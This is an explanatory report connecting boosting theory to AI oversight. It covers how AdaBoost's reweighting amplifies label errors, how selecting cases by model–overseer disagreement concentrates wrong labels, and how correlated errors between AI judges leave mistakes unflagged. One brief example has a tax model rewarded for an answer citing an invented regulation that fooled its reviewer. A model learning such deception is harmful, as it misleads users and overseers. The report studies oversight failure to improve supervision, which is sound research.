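# Label Errors and Hard-Case Oversight: What Boosting Theory Predicts

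## Boosting and oversight: the shared idea of concentrating on failures

Boosting is a family of machine-learning methods that build one accurate classifier out of many inaccurate ones. A boosting algorithm trains a simple classifier, gives more weight to the examples that classifier gets wrong, and trains another on the reweighted data. It repeats these steps, then combines the classifiers' predictions by vote. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced the best-known version, AdaBoost, in 1995. AdaBoost works very well when the labels are correct, but it can do badly when some are wrong, because mislabeled examples keep turning up among the mistakes and gaining weight.

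People who supervise AI systems often work in much the same way, usually without boosting in mind. For example, a company training a model to answer tax questions might have reviewers mark a sample of answers right or wrong. The team can't afford to check everything, so it spends the next month's labelling budget on the kinds of questions where answers were marked wrong. Most of those answers are wrong, but a few are correct answers that a reviewer judged by last year's rules. These get the same extra attention as the real failures, and the model learns the outdated rules.

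Boosting theory may help predict when concentrating supervision on failures multiplies the overseers' own errors in this way. Researchers have worked out mathematically what concentrating on mistakes achieves and under which assumptions.

### How labels train AI systems

In supervised learning, an algorithm receives a training set of m examples, each with an input x and a label y, and produces a rule that predicts labels for new inputs. When there are two possible labels, they are conventionally written +1 and −1. The training error is the fraction of training examples on which the rule disagrees with the given label. That label is the algorithm's only information about the correct answer. In this report, an overseer is whoever or whatever supplies the labels or verdicts: a person, a panel, a model acting as judge, or an automatic checker such as a program that runs tests on code.

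Long written answers rarely have a single correct label, so developers often collect preference pairs instead, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label for which is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists human annotators, expert raters, AI feedback and task verifiers as possible sources of these labels. Human annotators make these judgments under instructions and time pressure, and reasonable annotators disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of a systematic error, in which a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

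A reward model is trained on these comparisons to take a prompt and a response and output a numerical score. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the probability that the overseer prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the overseers' recorded choices as probable as possible. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version, as *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) describes. An error in the preference labels can therefore reach the language model through the scores.

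Red-teaming is a search for inputs that make a model fail. People or other models can do the searching, and the failures may be harmful instructions, false statements or anything else the developer wants to prevent. In a red-teaming loop, the team labels the failures it finds, trains the model on them and searches again. Here too, the training depends on an overseer, human or automated, to decide which outputs count as failures.

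### Weak and strong learning

Boosting began as an answer to a theoretical question. In the late 1980s, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether every problem that has a weak learner also has a strong one. A strong learner is an algorithm that, given enough examples and time, produces a rule with an error as small as one likes. A weak learner only has to do slightly better than guessing, say 51% correct on a two-way choice, but it must do so on any weighting of the examples, including weightings chosen to be difficult.

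Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that it does. The obvious approach, running the weak learner many times and taking a majority vote, does not work in general, and Kearns had already argued as much. Schapire's construction changes the examples between runs:

- The weak learner trains on ordinary examples and produces a rule h1.
- It trains again on a stream in which h1 is right about half the time and wrong about half the time, so that h1 is no better than a coin flip there. This gives h2.
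- It trains once more, only on examples where h1 and h2 disagree, and produces h3.

The majority vote of the three rules has error at most 3a² − 2a³, where a is each rule's error on its own stream. An error of 40% therefore falls to at most 35.2%. This gain is modest, but applying the procedure recursively, with the improved rule as the new starting point, reduces the error as far as desired.

### AdaBoost

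AdaBoost keeps the idea of concentrating on failures but uses a much simpler procedure than earlier boosting methods. *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) gave the algorithm, shown here in its now standard notation:

1. Give each of the m examples the weight 1/m.
2. Train the weak learner on the weighted examples to get a classifier h.
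3. Add up the weights of the examples that h gets wrong. This sum is the weighted error e.
4. Give h the vote a = 0.5 ln((1−e)/e).
5. Multiply the weight of each misclassified example by exp(a), and the weight of each other example by exp(−a).
6. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1, and go back to step 2.

After T rounds, the final classifier adds up the votes for +1 and the votes for −1 and outputs the label with the larger total. A classifier with e near one half gets a vote near zero, and an accurate one gets a large vote. Some learning algorithms can use the example weights directly. For those that cannot, one can draw a new training set at random with probabilities proportional to the weights, so that examples with large weights appear several times (Dietterich, 1999, *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*).

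Suppose there are ten correctly labelled examples, each with weight 0.1, and the first classifier gets three of them wrong. Then e = 0.3 and a = 0.5 ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.42. The update multiplies the three misclassified weights by about 1.53, giving 0.153 each, and the other seven by about 0.65, giving 0.065 each. Dividing by the new total, 0.917, gives each misclassified example a weight of 1/6 (about 0.167) and each of the others 1/14 (about 0.071). The three misclassified examples' share of the total weight therefore rises from 30% to exactly 50%.

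The vote in step 4 always produces an even split, so the previous round's classifier has an error of exactly one half on the new weights. The weak learner therefore cannot succeed by returning the same classifier again and has to find a different pattern in the data.

Suppose the second classifier gets the original three right but misses three of the light examples. Its error is 3/14, or 0.21, and its vote is 0.65. If the third misses three of the four examples that neither of the first two missed, its error is 0.14 and its vote is 0.92. The toy example in Schapire's lecture slides, *Boosting*, has the same errors and votes. Any two of the three votes outweigh the remaining one, and at most one classifier misses each example, so the final vote labels all ten correctly, although each classifier alone gets three wrong.

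### The guarantee on clean data

A weak learner's advantage over guessing in a round is 0.5 minus its weighted error. Freund and Schapire proved that if this advantage is at least γ in every round, the training error of the final vote after T rounds is at most exp(−2γ²T).

We can sketch the proof by skipping the division in step 6 and tracking the total weight. Each round multiplies this total by 2√(e(1−e)), which is below 1 whenever e is below one half. If the final vote gets an example wrong, the votes against its label were at least as large as the votes for it, so its weight has grown at least as much as it has shrunk and is still at least 1/m. The total is therefore at least the fraction of examples that the vote gets wrong. Since the total shrinks exponentially, that fraction must shrink with it.

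With m examples, a training error below 1/m means no errors, and AdaBoost reaches this after at most slightly more than ln(m)/(2γ²) rounds. For a thousand examples and a weak learner that is right 60% of the time (γ = 0.1), that is 346 rounds. A million examples need only twice as many. Halving the advantage to 0.05 raises the figure for a thousand examples to 1,382. The bound is loose. In the ten-example case, it still allows errors on about half the examples after three rounds, although there are actually none. In *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, Long and Servedio (2008) give the guarantee for noise-free data as on the order of log(m)/γ² rounds, with γ defined a little differently, and then prove that random label errors can destroy it.

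Unlike earlier boosting algorithms, AdaBoost does not need to know the weak learner's advantage, γ, in advance. But the weak learner must have that advantage on the weightings AdaBoost produces, which move further from the original data with each round. Freund and Schapire expected weak learners to do worse on these weightings in practice.

A guarantee about training error is of little use if the final vote fails on new cases. The final vote often does well on them, and the standard explanation uses the margin, which is the model's score for the given label. In AdaBoost, the margin of an example is the total vote for its label minus the total vote against it, divided by the sum of all the votes. It lies between −1 and 1, is positive when the final vote agrees with the label, and is larger when a greater share of the vote goes to the label. In the ten-example case, the example that no classifier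 missed has a margin of 1, while the three that the third classifier missed have a margin of only 0.08.

Schapire reports a run on a letter-recognition dataset in which the training error had reached zero by the fifth round. The test error kept falling, from 8.4% after five rounds to 3.3% after 100 and 3.1% after 1,000. Over the same period, the smallest margin on any training example rose from 0.14 to 0.55. Freund and Schapire (1999) explain in *A Short Introduction to Boosting* that larger margins on the training set give a better bound on the error on new cases, and that this bound does not depend on the number of rounds.

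The margin, like the training error, is measured against the given label, so a high margin on a mislabelled example means that the classifiers agree strongly on a wrong answer. Freund and Schapire noted that the examples with the highest weights often turn out to be mislabelled or inherently ambiguous.

### Setting boosting beside oversight

The parts of AdaBoost correspond fairly naturally to the parts of an oversight process:

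| Boosting | Oversight |
|---|---|
| Training example | A prompt with one response, or a preference pair |
| Given label | The overseer's verdict |
| Weight on an example | Labelling effort, number of copies in the training data, or weight in the loss |
| Weak learner's work in one round | One training run |
| Misclassified example | A case where the model's answer conflicts with the verdict |
| Margin | The model's score for the answer the overseer chose |
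| Weighted vote of all rounds | Usually no counterpart: the latest model replaces the earlier ones |

For reward models, the resemblance to boosting is closer than the table suggests. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes reward-model training as logistic regression on differences in reward. The preferred response's score minus the rejected one's behaves like a margin. Under this loss, a pair that the model ranks against the label by a gap of 3 produces a gradient on the scores about twenty times as large as a pair that it ranks with the label by the same gap. Training therefore already concentrates somewhat on apparent mistakes before anyone decides to collect more hard cases.

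Researchers have made related comparisons, but they tend to give the overseer a different role. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) and *EnsemW2S* (2025) use AdaBoost to combine several weak models that then supervise a stronger one. *Escaping Collapse* (2025) interprets a whole training loop for language models as boosting, in which a weak labeller supplies responses to prompts and the weights shift towards the difficult prompts. In these three works the labeller acts as the weak learner, so boosting is meant to correct its mistakes. In the table above, the overseer supplies the labels themselves, and boosting has no way to correct mistakes in those.

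The match is loose in other respects. AdaBoost reweights a fixed set of labelled examples, whereas a red team looks for cases that were not in the data. Schapire's 1990 construction is closer to red-teaming because it draws fresh examples and keeps those on which two earlier rules disagree, but it assumes that every fresh example is correctly labelled. AdaBoost's formula also determines how much weight each example gets, and an example that stays misclassified can keep gaining weight each round, while a red team can limit how much of its budget goes to any group of cases.

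The most important difference is probably that overseers can change a label, whereas AdaBoost has no step for checking one. The tax company can send a flagged answer to a second reviewer who knows this year's rules before anyone trains on it. The second review costs money that could have paid for labels on new questions, and how well that money is spent depends on how many of the flags are wrong.

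## What makes a case hard, and how selection changes the share of wrong labels

When a reviewer at the tax company marks an answer wrong, the team learns only that the reviewer's verdict conflicts with the model's answer. The question may be unusual, the model may be too weak for it, or the reviewer may have made a mistake. Extra weight helps in some of these cases and hurts in others, and how the team selects examples largely determines how many of each it trains on.

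### Five reasons a case looks hard

A case may be hard because it is rare in the training data. A tax model trained on thousands of questions from ordinary employees and four from people who changed country mid-year will probably get the next question about such a move wrong. If the label is right and the model can learn the rule, giving the case more weight helps, though adding similar examples usually helps more. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) likewise suggests that developers may need to gather more of these atypical cases.

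A case may be hard because the model lacks the capacity to fit it. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) gives the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow a quadratic curve, where removing the outlying points does little to improve the fit. Giving those points more weight doesn't help much either, because the line moves towards them and away from the others. A larger model would solve the problem, and boosting can too, by combining the votes of many classifiers, but retraining the same single model cannot.

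Competent people may disagree about a case. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, replicated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies, with 13 language models and three PhD students applying the same written rules. One task concerned "climate securitization" (roughly, treating climate change as a security threat), which even specialists find hard to define. The models disagreed with each other more on the texts that also divided the students. If such a text gets more weight in training, the model learns one coder's reading of it. Clarifying a vague set of rules, however, raised agreement in the study, both among the humans and between humans and models.

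A case may be hard simply because its label is wrong. In SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly" is labelled "negative". Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) list several similar errors in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*. Giving such a case more weight does harm because it pushes the model towards the error.

Finally, a case may be hard because someone built it to fool the model or the overseer. AdVQA, a dataset of questions about images, kept questions that had fooled models. Giving such questions extra weight should help if their labels are right. But if a case fooled the overseer, its label is wrong and extra weight does harm. For example, if a reviewer approves a wrong tax answer that cites an invented regulation, giving that approval extra weight in training teaches the model to invent regulations.

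Maini and colleagues found that common measures of hardness, such as how late a network learns an example, tend to give similar scores to rare, complex and mislabelled examples. Their alternative is to train a network on half of the data, continue training on the other half, and record when it forgets each example from the first half. Networks forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones slowly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 10% of the labels changed at random, this measure scored 0.94 at picking out the wrong labels, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The older measures scored between 0.58 and 0.90. Real labelling errors are probably harder to find than these random ones, since people tend to confuse things that look alike.

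The data alone may not show whether some labels are wrong. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) points out that when a region of the data contains only a few examples and their labels conflict, the odd one out could be an error or a useful exception. Somebody then has to look at the case again.

### Three models of label noise

Theorists describe labelling errors with a few standard models, and the choice between them matters a great deal for what selection does. Write η(x) for the probability that the label on input x is wrong. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise*, define the three main models as follows:

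- Under random classification noise, η(x) is the same number η for every input, with η below one half, and each label flips independently.
- Under Massart noise, each label still flips independently, but η(x) can differ from input to input in any way at all, as long as it never exceeds a bound η below one half. The learner does not know η(x).
- Under adversarial noise, also called the agnostic model, an adversary flips any labels it likes, up to some fraction of the total below one half. No limit applies to a single input, so every label on a given topic can be wrong.

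*Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise* (Servedio, 2003) uses the still harsher malicious model, in which the adversary can change the inputs of the corrupted examples as well as their labels.

Random noise describes tired annotators fairly well if their mistakes are unrelated to the question. If they make more mistakes on long answers, Massart noise describes them better. Massart noise also suits hard questions, as long as the overseer is more likely to be right than wrong on each one. Diakonikolas and colleagues give the example that people are more likely to misread a cursive "e" as an "a" than to misread a capital letter. The adversarial model suits manipulated overseers, or the malicious model if the manipulator also writes the inputs.

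Honest overseers can also violate the Massart noise condition, which caps the chance of a wrong label on every question at some rate below one half. The tax reviewer who applies last year's rules is wrong nearly every time on questions where the rules have changed.

The Massart bound can be far above the average error rate. An overseer who is wrong on 5% of all cases may be wrong on 40% of one kind of case, and a selection rule that favours that kind raises the share of wrong labels from the average towards the bound.

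It is unclear how noisy real preference data are. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates noise rates of 1.4% to 48% for five public datasets. These are the shares of labels flagged by Cleanlab, a tool that looks for label errors by comparing each label with a model's predictions. A flag may mark a wrong label, a near tie or a mistake by the model. The range is so wide that the figures are probably best read as rates of disagreement between the labels and the model.

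### Selecting by input and selecting by disagreement

Input-based selection chooses cases before anyone labels them, based on the input or the model's uncertainty about it. Most active learning, in which the learner chooses what the overseer labels next, works this way. Disagreement-based selection picks labeled cases where the model's answer conflicts with the label. AdaBoost does this by raising the weight of misclassified examples.

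Under random classification noise, every label has the same probability η of being wrong, so input-based selection leaves the noise rate unchanged, and hard questions have on average the same share of wrong labels as easy ones. This assumes that the model has not already trained on these labels, since its uncertainty could then carry information about them. Disagreement-based selection raises the share of wrong labels even under random noise, because a wrong label is itself a cause of disagreement.

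If the overseer's errors cluster on hard inputs, both methods raise the noise share. Suppose the tax company has 800 routine questions, on which the model is wrong 5% of the time, and 200 difficult ones, on which it is wrong 40% of the time. The reviewers are wrong on 7.6% of questions overall. In one version of the story their errors fall evenly. In the other they are wrong on 2% of the routine questions and 30% of the difficult ones. If the errors of model and reviewer are independent within each group, and every verdict is simply right or wrong, the noise shares come out as follows:

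| Questions selected | Reviewer errors spread evenly | Reviewer errors clustered on difficult questions |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| The 200 difficult ones (input-based) | 7.6% | 30% |
| Those where model and reviewer conflict (disagreement-based) | 38% | 35% |

Input-based selection is therefore safe only to the extent that the overseer labels hard questions about as accurately as easy ones. Disagreement-based selection produces a high share of wrong labels in both versions.

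Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect of disagreement-based selection on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 classes. According to the more thorough relabelling of its 50,000 validation images, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Among the images where a widely used classifier, ResNet-50, disagrees with the original label, 28% of the labels are wrong. That share rises to 61% among the 1,892 images where all 66 classifiers in one group disagree with the label. Another 26% of those 1,892 images have a correct label but show several labelled objects. Only 11% have a correct label and a single labelled object that no classifier names, which is presumably the kind of image that people who collect failures want.

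Guo's accounting works for any selection rule. The share of wrong labels after selection equals the original share times the fraction of wrong labels that the rule keeps, divided by the fraction of all labels that it keeps. The 66 classifiers together kept about 21% of the wrong labels but under 4% of the images, so the share of wrong labels rose about 5.5-fold. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) uses this concentration of wrong labels to find errors. Of the benchmark items that Land flagged from patterns in many models' responses, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the other items.

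Two finished datasets do not show the effect. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that classifiers got wrong, and by one annotator's count about 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet. In AdVQA, 10.5% of the official answers had support from fewer than half of the annotators, versus 19.2% in the ordinary dataset Guo compared it with. For both datasets, people reviewed the cases after models had failed on them. ImageNet-A's builders kept only clear pictures of a single object, and AdVQA's removed questions that annotators judged invalid. That review is a plausible explanation, but Guo proposed it for AdVQA only after seeing the result, and the ImageNet-A annotator could not decide on 60 of the 200 images.

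### Who is wrong when the model and the overseer disagree

A short calculation shows how many disagreements are the overseer's fault. Suppose there are two possible answers, the overseer is wrong with probability e, the model is wrong with probability m, and the errors are independent. The two then disagree in exactly two situations:

- The overseer is wrong and the model is right, with probability e(1 − m).
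- The model is wrong and the overseer is right, with probability m(1 − e).

If both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer and no disagreement appears. The overseer is therefore the one in error in this share of the disagreements:

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + m(1 − e))

For an overseer who is wrong 10% of the time, 1,000 cases divide up as follows on average:

| Model error | Disagreements | Overseer wrong | Model wrong | Overseer's share of the errors |
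|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 420 | 60 | 360 | 14% |
| 20% | 260 | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 10% | 180 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 2% | 116 | 98 | 18 | 84% |

The share of wrong labels rises from the first row to the last mainly because the model's own mistakes drop out of the selected cases, not because the overseer gets worse. The share is above the overall noise rate of 10% in every row, and this holds algebraically whenever the model does better than guessing.

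At e = m, the label and the model are equally likely to be wrong. While the model is less accurate than the overseer, most of the selected labels are right, and giving them extra weight improves the model on balance. Once the model is more accurate than the overseer, most of the selected labels are wrong, and the extra weight does more harm than good. A model that improves over repeated rounds of training moves down the table.

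Someone has to adjudicate a sample to determine which side of the crossover a process is on, because the number of disagreements stays the same when e and m are swapped. For example, an overseer with a 10% error rate and a model with a 2% error rate disagree on 116 cases per thousand, and so do an overseer at 2% and a model at 10%.

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) reports a small adjudication in which a person and a language model labelled the permissions that AI agents should have for 60 tasks. They disagreed on 20, and reviewers traced 10 of these disagreements to errors by the person and 8 to errors by the model, and judged 2 ambiguous. The person and the model also disagreed 24 times about how sensitive each task's data were, and there the person was right in 17 cases and the model in 6. These samples are small, but they suggest that the same overseer and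 model can be near the crossover on one question and well short of it on another.

Some automatic checkers are far past that point. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed. In four of the six benchmarks, the physicists audited only questions where every attempt had been marked wrong. Of these 250 failures, they attributed 12 to the model. In 143 cases the question or its reference solution was defective, and in 95 the grading program had rejected a correct answer, sometimes only because the model had written an equivalent formula in another form. Requiring every attempt to fail probably raised the overseer's share of the errors, since it screens out the model's occasional slips. Some of the 143 questions were also ambiguous and had no single right answer, so the checker's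 verdict on them wasn't clearly wrong. Even so, if a developer gave those 250 verdicts extra weight in training, very few of them would correct a real mistake by the model.

Coding tests show a milder version. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 programming problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems. Many of the tests required details missing from the description, such as a particular function name. Three experts had reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after finding flaws in roughly 30% of its tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

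Even when few labels in a dataset are wrong, they can make up a large share of the cases that a very accurate model gets wrong. On CIFAR-10, only 0.8% of the test labels conflict with the most common human vote. But when Guo kept only the images that several highly accurate classifiers all got wrong, the strictest rules left 13 to 36 images, and about half of them had wrong labels.

The calculation also assumes that every case has a correct answer. When careful people disagree on the answer, e and m have no clear meaning, and selecting cases by disagreement tends to pick up these cases too. In VQA v2, the dataset Guo compared with AdVQA, 19% of questions have an official answer that fewer than half of the annotators gave. The share is 66% among questions that all six tested models got wrong.

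### Errors the model and the overseer share

Independence is a convenient assumption and usually a false one. In the tax example with clustered errors, the model and the reviewers both struggle with the difficult questions, so they are wrong together more often than their overall error rates would predict. Let c be the probability that both are wrong. The overseer is then wrong alone with probability e − c, the model is wrong alone with probability m − c, and the overseer's share of the disagreements becomes:

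(e − c) / (e + m − 2c)

The errors are independent when c = em. Whatever the value of c, the overseer's share is 50% when e = m. When e and m differ, raising c moves the share further from 50%. With e = 10% and m = 20%, raising c from 2% to 6% lowers the overseer's share from 31% to 22%, but it also raises the fraction of the overseer's errors that produce no flag from 20% to 60%.

Measurements on AI judges suggest that c can be large. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested language models on choosing the better of two responses. Three leading models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time and erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two independent judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong in 0.64% of cases, and 7.7 times that is about 4.9%. At that rate, if one of these models supervised another, roughly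 six in ten of the supervisor's errors would go unflagged because both models would make them, and the supervisor would be wrong in half of the disagreements.

A weaker overseer whose errors are less correlated with the model's has the opposite problem. The smaller open-weight judges in the same study were wrong 34% of the time, and the six leading models tested were wrong 11% of the time on average. The correlation between the two groups' errors was only 0.07. If the overseer's error rate is e, the model's is m, and their errors have correlation ρ, then both are wrong at rate c = em + ρ√(e(1−e)m(1−m)), which is about 5% here. The model would share only one in seven of the overseer's errors, so disagreements would flag the rest, but the overseer would be wrong in 82% of those disagreements.

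Shared errors are probably becoming more common. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors are more correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. The evidence on developers is mixed, since Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as between models from one company.

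With more than two possible answers, comparing the label with the classifier's prediction can expose an error even when both are wrong, because they may be wrong in different ways. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so if errors were independent, nearly every wrong label would conflict with the classifier's prediction. Guo found that a typical classifier repeats about half of the wrong labels. Many of these classifiers were trained on ImageNet's own training labels, which may explain much of the overlap.

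Training on an overseer's labels can therefore raise c by itself. Land found a reward model that agreed with 78% of the labels identified as wrong, while comparable models agreed with 38%, and suspected that it had been trained on the benchmark or tuned too closely to it. The same could happen to the tax model. If it learns last year's rules from its reviewers, it will stop disagreeing with them on those questions, so the errors will no longer be flagged even though the model still makes them.

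## Why AdaBoost fails when labels are wrong

In every round, AdaBoost gives more weight to the examples whose labels disagree with the current weak classifier's predictions, so a few mislabeled examples can hold a large share of the total weight after a single update.

### How wrong labels reach half the weight

Suppose 100 of 1,000 training examples have flipped labels, and the first classifier gives the true answer every time. It then conflicts with the given label on exactly those 100 examples, so its weighted error is 0.1 and its vote is 0.5 ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.10. The update multiplies the weight of each mislabelled example by 3 and the weight of every other example by 1/3. The total falls to 0.6, and AdaBoost divides all the weights by it:

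| | Examples | Weight each, before | After multiplying | After dividing by 0.6 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 100 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 50% |
| Correctly labelled | 900 | 0.001 | 0.00033 | 0.00056 | 50% |

The mislabelled examples' share of the total weight has risen from 10% to 50%, and each one now has nine times the weight of a clean one. *Additive Logistic Regression* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2000) gives a form of the update that multiplies each misclassified example's weight by (1−e)/e, where e is the weighted error, and leaves the other weights unchanged before rescaling. At e = 0.1 the multiplier is 9.

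Whatever the noise rate, AdaBoost's update gives half the total weight to the examples the latest classifier got wrong. If 1% of the labels were wrong and the first classifier were perfect, the ten mislabelled examples would get half the weight, and each would outweigh a clean example 99 to one. The concentration factor (how many times more weight a selected case gets than under uniform training) is 1/(2e) at noise rate e, which is 5 at 10% noise and 50 at 1%. Better labelling reduces the number of errors, but each remaining error can get far more weight.

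Most first classifiers also make mistakes of their own, which take some of the extra weight. If 10% of the labels are wrong and the classifier's errors are independent of the label errors, one update has these effects:

| First classifier's error on the true answers | Noise share after one update |
|---|---|
| 40% | 11% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 2% | 42% |
| 0% | 50% |

Boosting usually starts near the top of this table, so the first few rounds may do little harm. But an example's weight depends on the combined vote of all rounds so far, and as that vote improves, wrong labels make up a larger share of the labels that conflict with it.

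In the next round, a classifier that predicts every true label has a weighted error of one half, so the weak learner has to find something else. Labels flipped at random contain no real pattern, so the weak learner either finds nothing, and boosting stops, or fits accidental features of the mislabelled examples. The guarantee for clean data does not prevent this. If the weak learner keeps its advantage in every round, the training error falls to zero, which means the final vote reproduces all 100 wrong labels.

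### Boosted decision trees on noisy data

Dietterich measured the damage with C4.5, a standard program for growing decision trees. The experiment compared single trees with two ways of combining many of them, AdaBoost and bagging. Bagging trains each tree on a random resample of the data and gives every tree an equal vote, so it pays no attention to which examples earlier trees got wrong. Dietterich took nine datasets, gave a random 0%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the examples a wrong label, and counted the datasets on which one method was significantly more accurate than another. Each entry below gives wins, losses and ties for the first-named method:

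| Wrong labels | AdaBoost against bagging | AdaBoost against a single tree | Bagging against a single tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5–0–4 | 6–0–3 | 4–0–5 |
| 5% | 1–5–3 | 3–3–3 | 6–0–3 |
| 10% | 1–6–2 | 2–3–4 | 5–0–4 |
| 20% | 0–6–3 | 3–6–0 | 7–0–2 |

Most of the reversal had already happened at 5% noise, a rate not unusual for human labels. Dietterich warns that the significance test detects differences too easily, and he chose the nine datasets partly because some of the methods had differed on them. Any single win is therefore doubtful, but these problems seem unlikely to explain a swing from 5–0 to 0–6.

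Dietterich also tracked the weights on one medical dataset, *sick*, with 20% label noise. The 560 mislabelled examples soon held half the total weight, despite being only a fifth of the data. Each had about four times the weight of a clean example, matching (1−e)/e at e = 0.2. The mislabelled share probably settles at half because a classifier that predicts every true label then gets a vote of zero and changes no weights. The individual trees had error rates near 45%, close to guessing. The test labels were noisy too, so a perfect tree would have shown an error of about 20%.

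Bagging may cope better because each resample leaves out about 37% of the examples, so more than a third of the trees are trained without any given wrong label. Dietterich suggested that this makes the trees more varied and their combined vote better, but did not test the explanation.

### From exponential weights to convex potentials

Researchers usually explained results like these by saying that AdaBoost's weights grow too fast. Friedman and colleagues showed that AdaBoost minimises, step by step, the average of the penalty exp(−z) over the training set, where z is an example's margin before it is divided by the sum of the votes. The steepness of the penalty at z determines the example's weight in the next round, so a flatter penalty makes the weights grow more slowly.

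Two later boosters use flatter penalties. LogitBoost minimises the logistic penalty ln(1 + exp(−z)), which developers also usually use to fit reward models. MadaBoost uses exp(−z) when z is positive and the straight line 1 − z otherwise. Under AdaBoost's penalty, an example with z = −5 gets 148 times the weight of an example with z = 0. It gets about twice the weight under the logistic penalty and the same weight under MadaBoost's.

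*A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) describes LogitBoost as much more robust to label noise than AdaBoost. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) adds that LogitBoost still fails when the noise is high. The open question was whether another penalty of this kind would solve the problem completely.

Long and Servedio answered it for a whole class of penalties, which they call convex potentials. A penalty φ(z) belongs to the class if it meets these conditions:

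- It is convex and never increases as z grows.
- Its slope changes continuously and is negative at z = 0.
- It approaches zero as z becomes large.

The penalties of AdaBoost, LogitBoost and MadaBoost all qualify.

### The theorem and its four examples

Long and Servedio proved that for any convex potential, and any rate of random classification noise above zero and below one half, there is a dataset of four examples where a booster that minimises the potential on the noisy labels gets two wrong, an error of 50%. Yet a weighted vote of two weak classifiers labels all four correctly, with a positive margin on each.

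This is the mildest standard kind of label noise. A larger sample would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the booster trains on the exact noisy distribution, with right and wrong labels in their expected proportions.

In the construction, each example is a point in the plane. The weak classifier h1 returns the first coordinate and h2 returns the second, with the sign as the answer and the size as the confidence. For some small positive number γ, the four examples, all with true label +1, are:

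- one "large-margin" example at (1, 0)
- one "puller" at (γ, 5γ)
- two "penalizers", both at (γ, −γ)

The classifier h1 is right about every example. With correct labels, a booster could keep increasing the weight of h1's vote, which would raise every example's score.

Now suppose that γ = 0.02, the noise rate is 10%, and the booster minimises AdaBoost's exponential penalty. One in ten copies of the large-margin example has the label −1, and the penalty on that copy grows exponentially with h1's vote. Raising the scores of the puller and the penalizers to 1 through h1 alone would require a vote of 50, which would give each mislabelled copy a penalty of exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹. The total penalty is lowest when h1's vote is only 1.17.

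That leaves the puller and the penalizers with about 0.02 each from h1, so the booster can reduce their penalties further only through h2. Raising h2's vote by 1 adds 0.10 to the puller's score and takes 0.02 from each penalizer's, so the puller gains more than the two penalizers lose together. The total penalty is lowest when h2's vote is 5.16. Each penalizer's score is then 0.02 × (1.17 − 5.16) ≈ −0.08, so the booster labels both −1.

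The average penalty at this solution is 0.858. With h1 alone, which makes no mistakes, the lowest possible average is 0.887. Long and Servedio describe this as a choice between a few errors with large penalties and many with small ones. The large penalties come from disagreeing with wrong labels on the large-margin example, and the booster keeps them from growing by misclassifying the penalizers by a small margin.

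The most damaging wrong labels in this construction are on the easiest example. For the tax company, the equivalent would be a reviewer's mistake on a routine question that the model answers very confidently, which would make the model's answer look like its worst failure.

The same reasoning works for any convex potential. Let η be the noise rate, and let f(z) = (1−η)φ(z) + ηφ(−z) be the average penalty on an example whose true label has score z. Write a for h1's vote and b for h2's. At the minimum, the derivative of the total penalty with respect to each vote is zero, which gives two conditions:

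- For h1: f′(a) + 2γf′(γ(a−b)) + γf′(γ(a+5b)) = 0
- For h2: 5f′(γ(a+5b)) = 2f′(γ(a−b))

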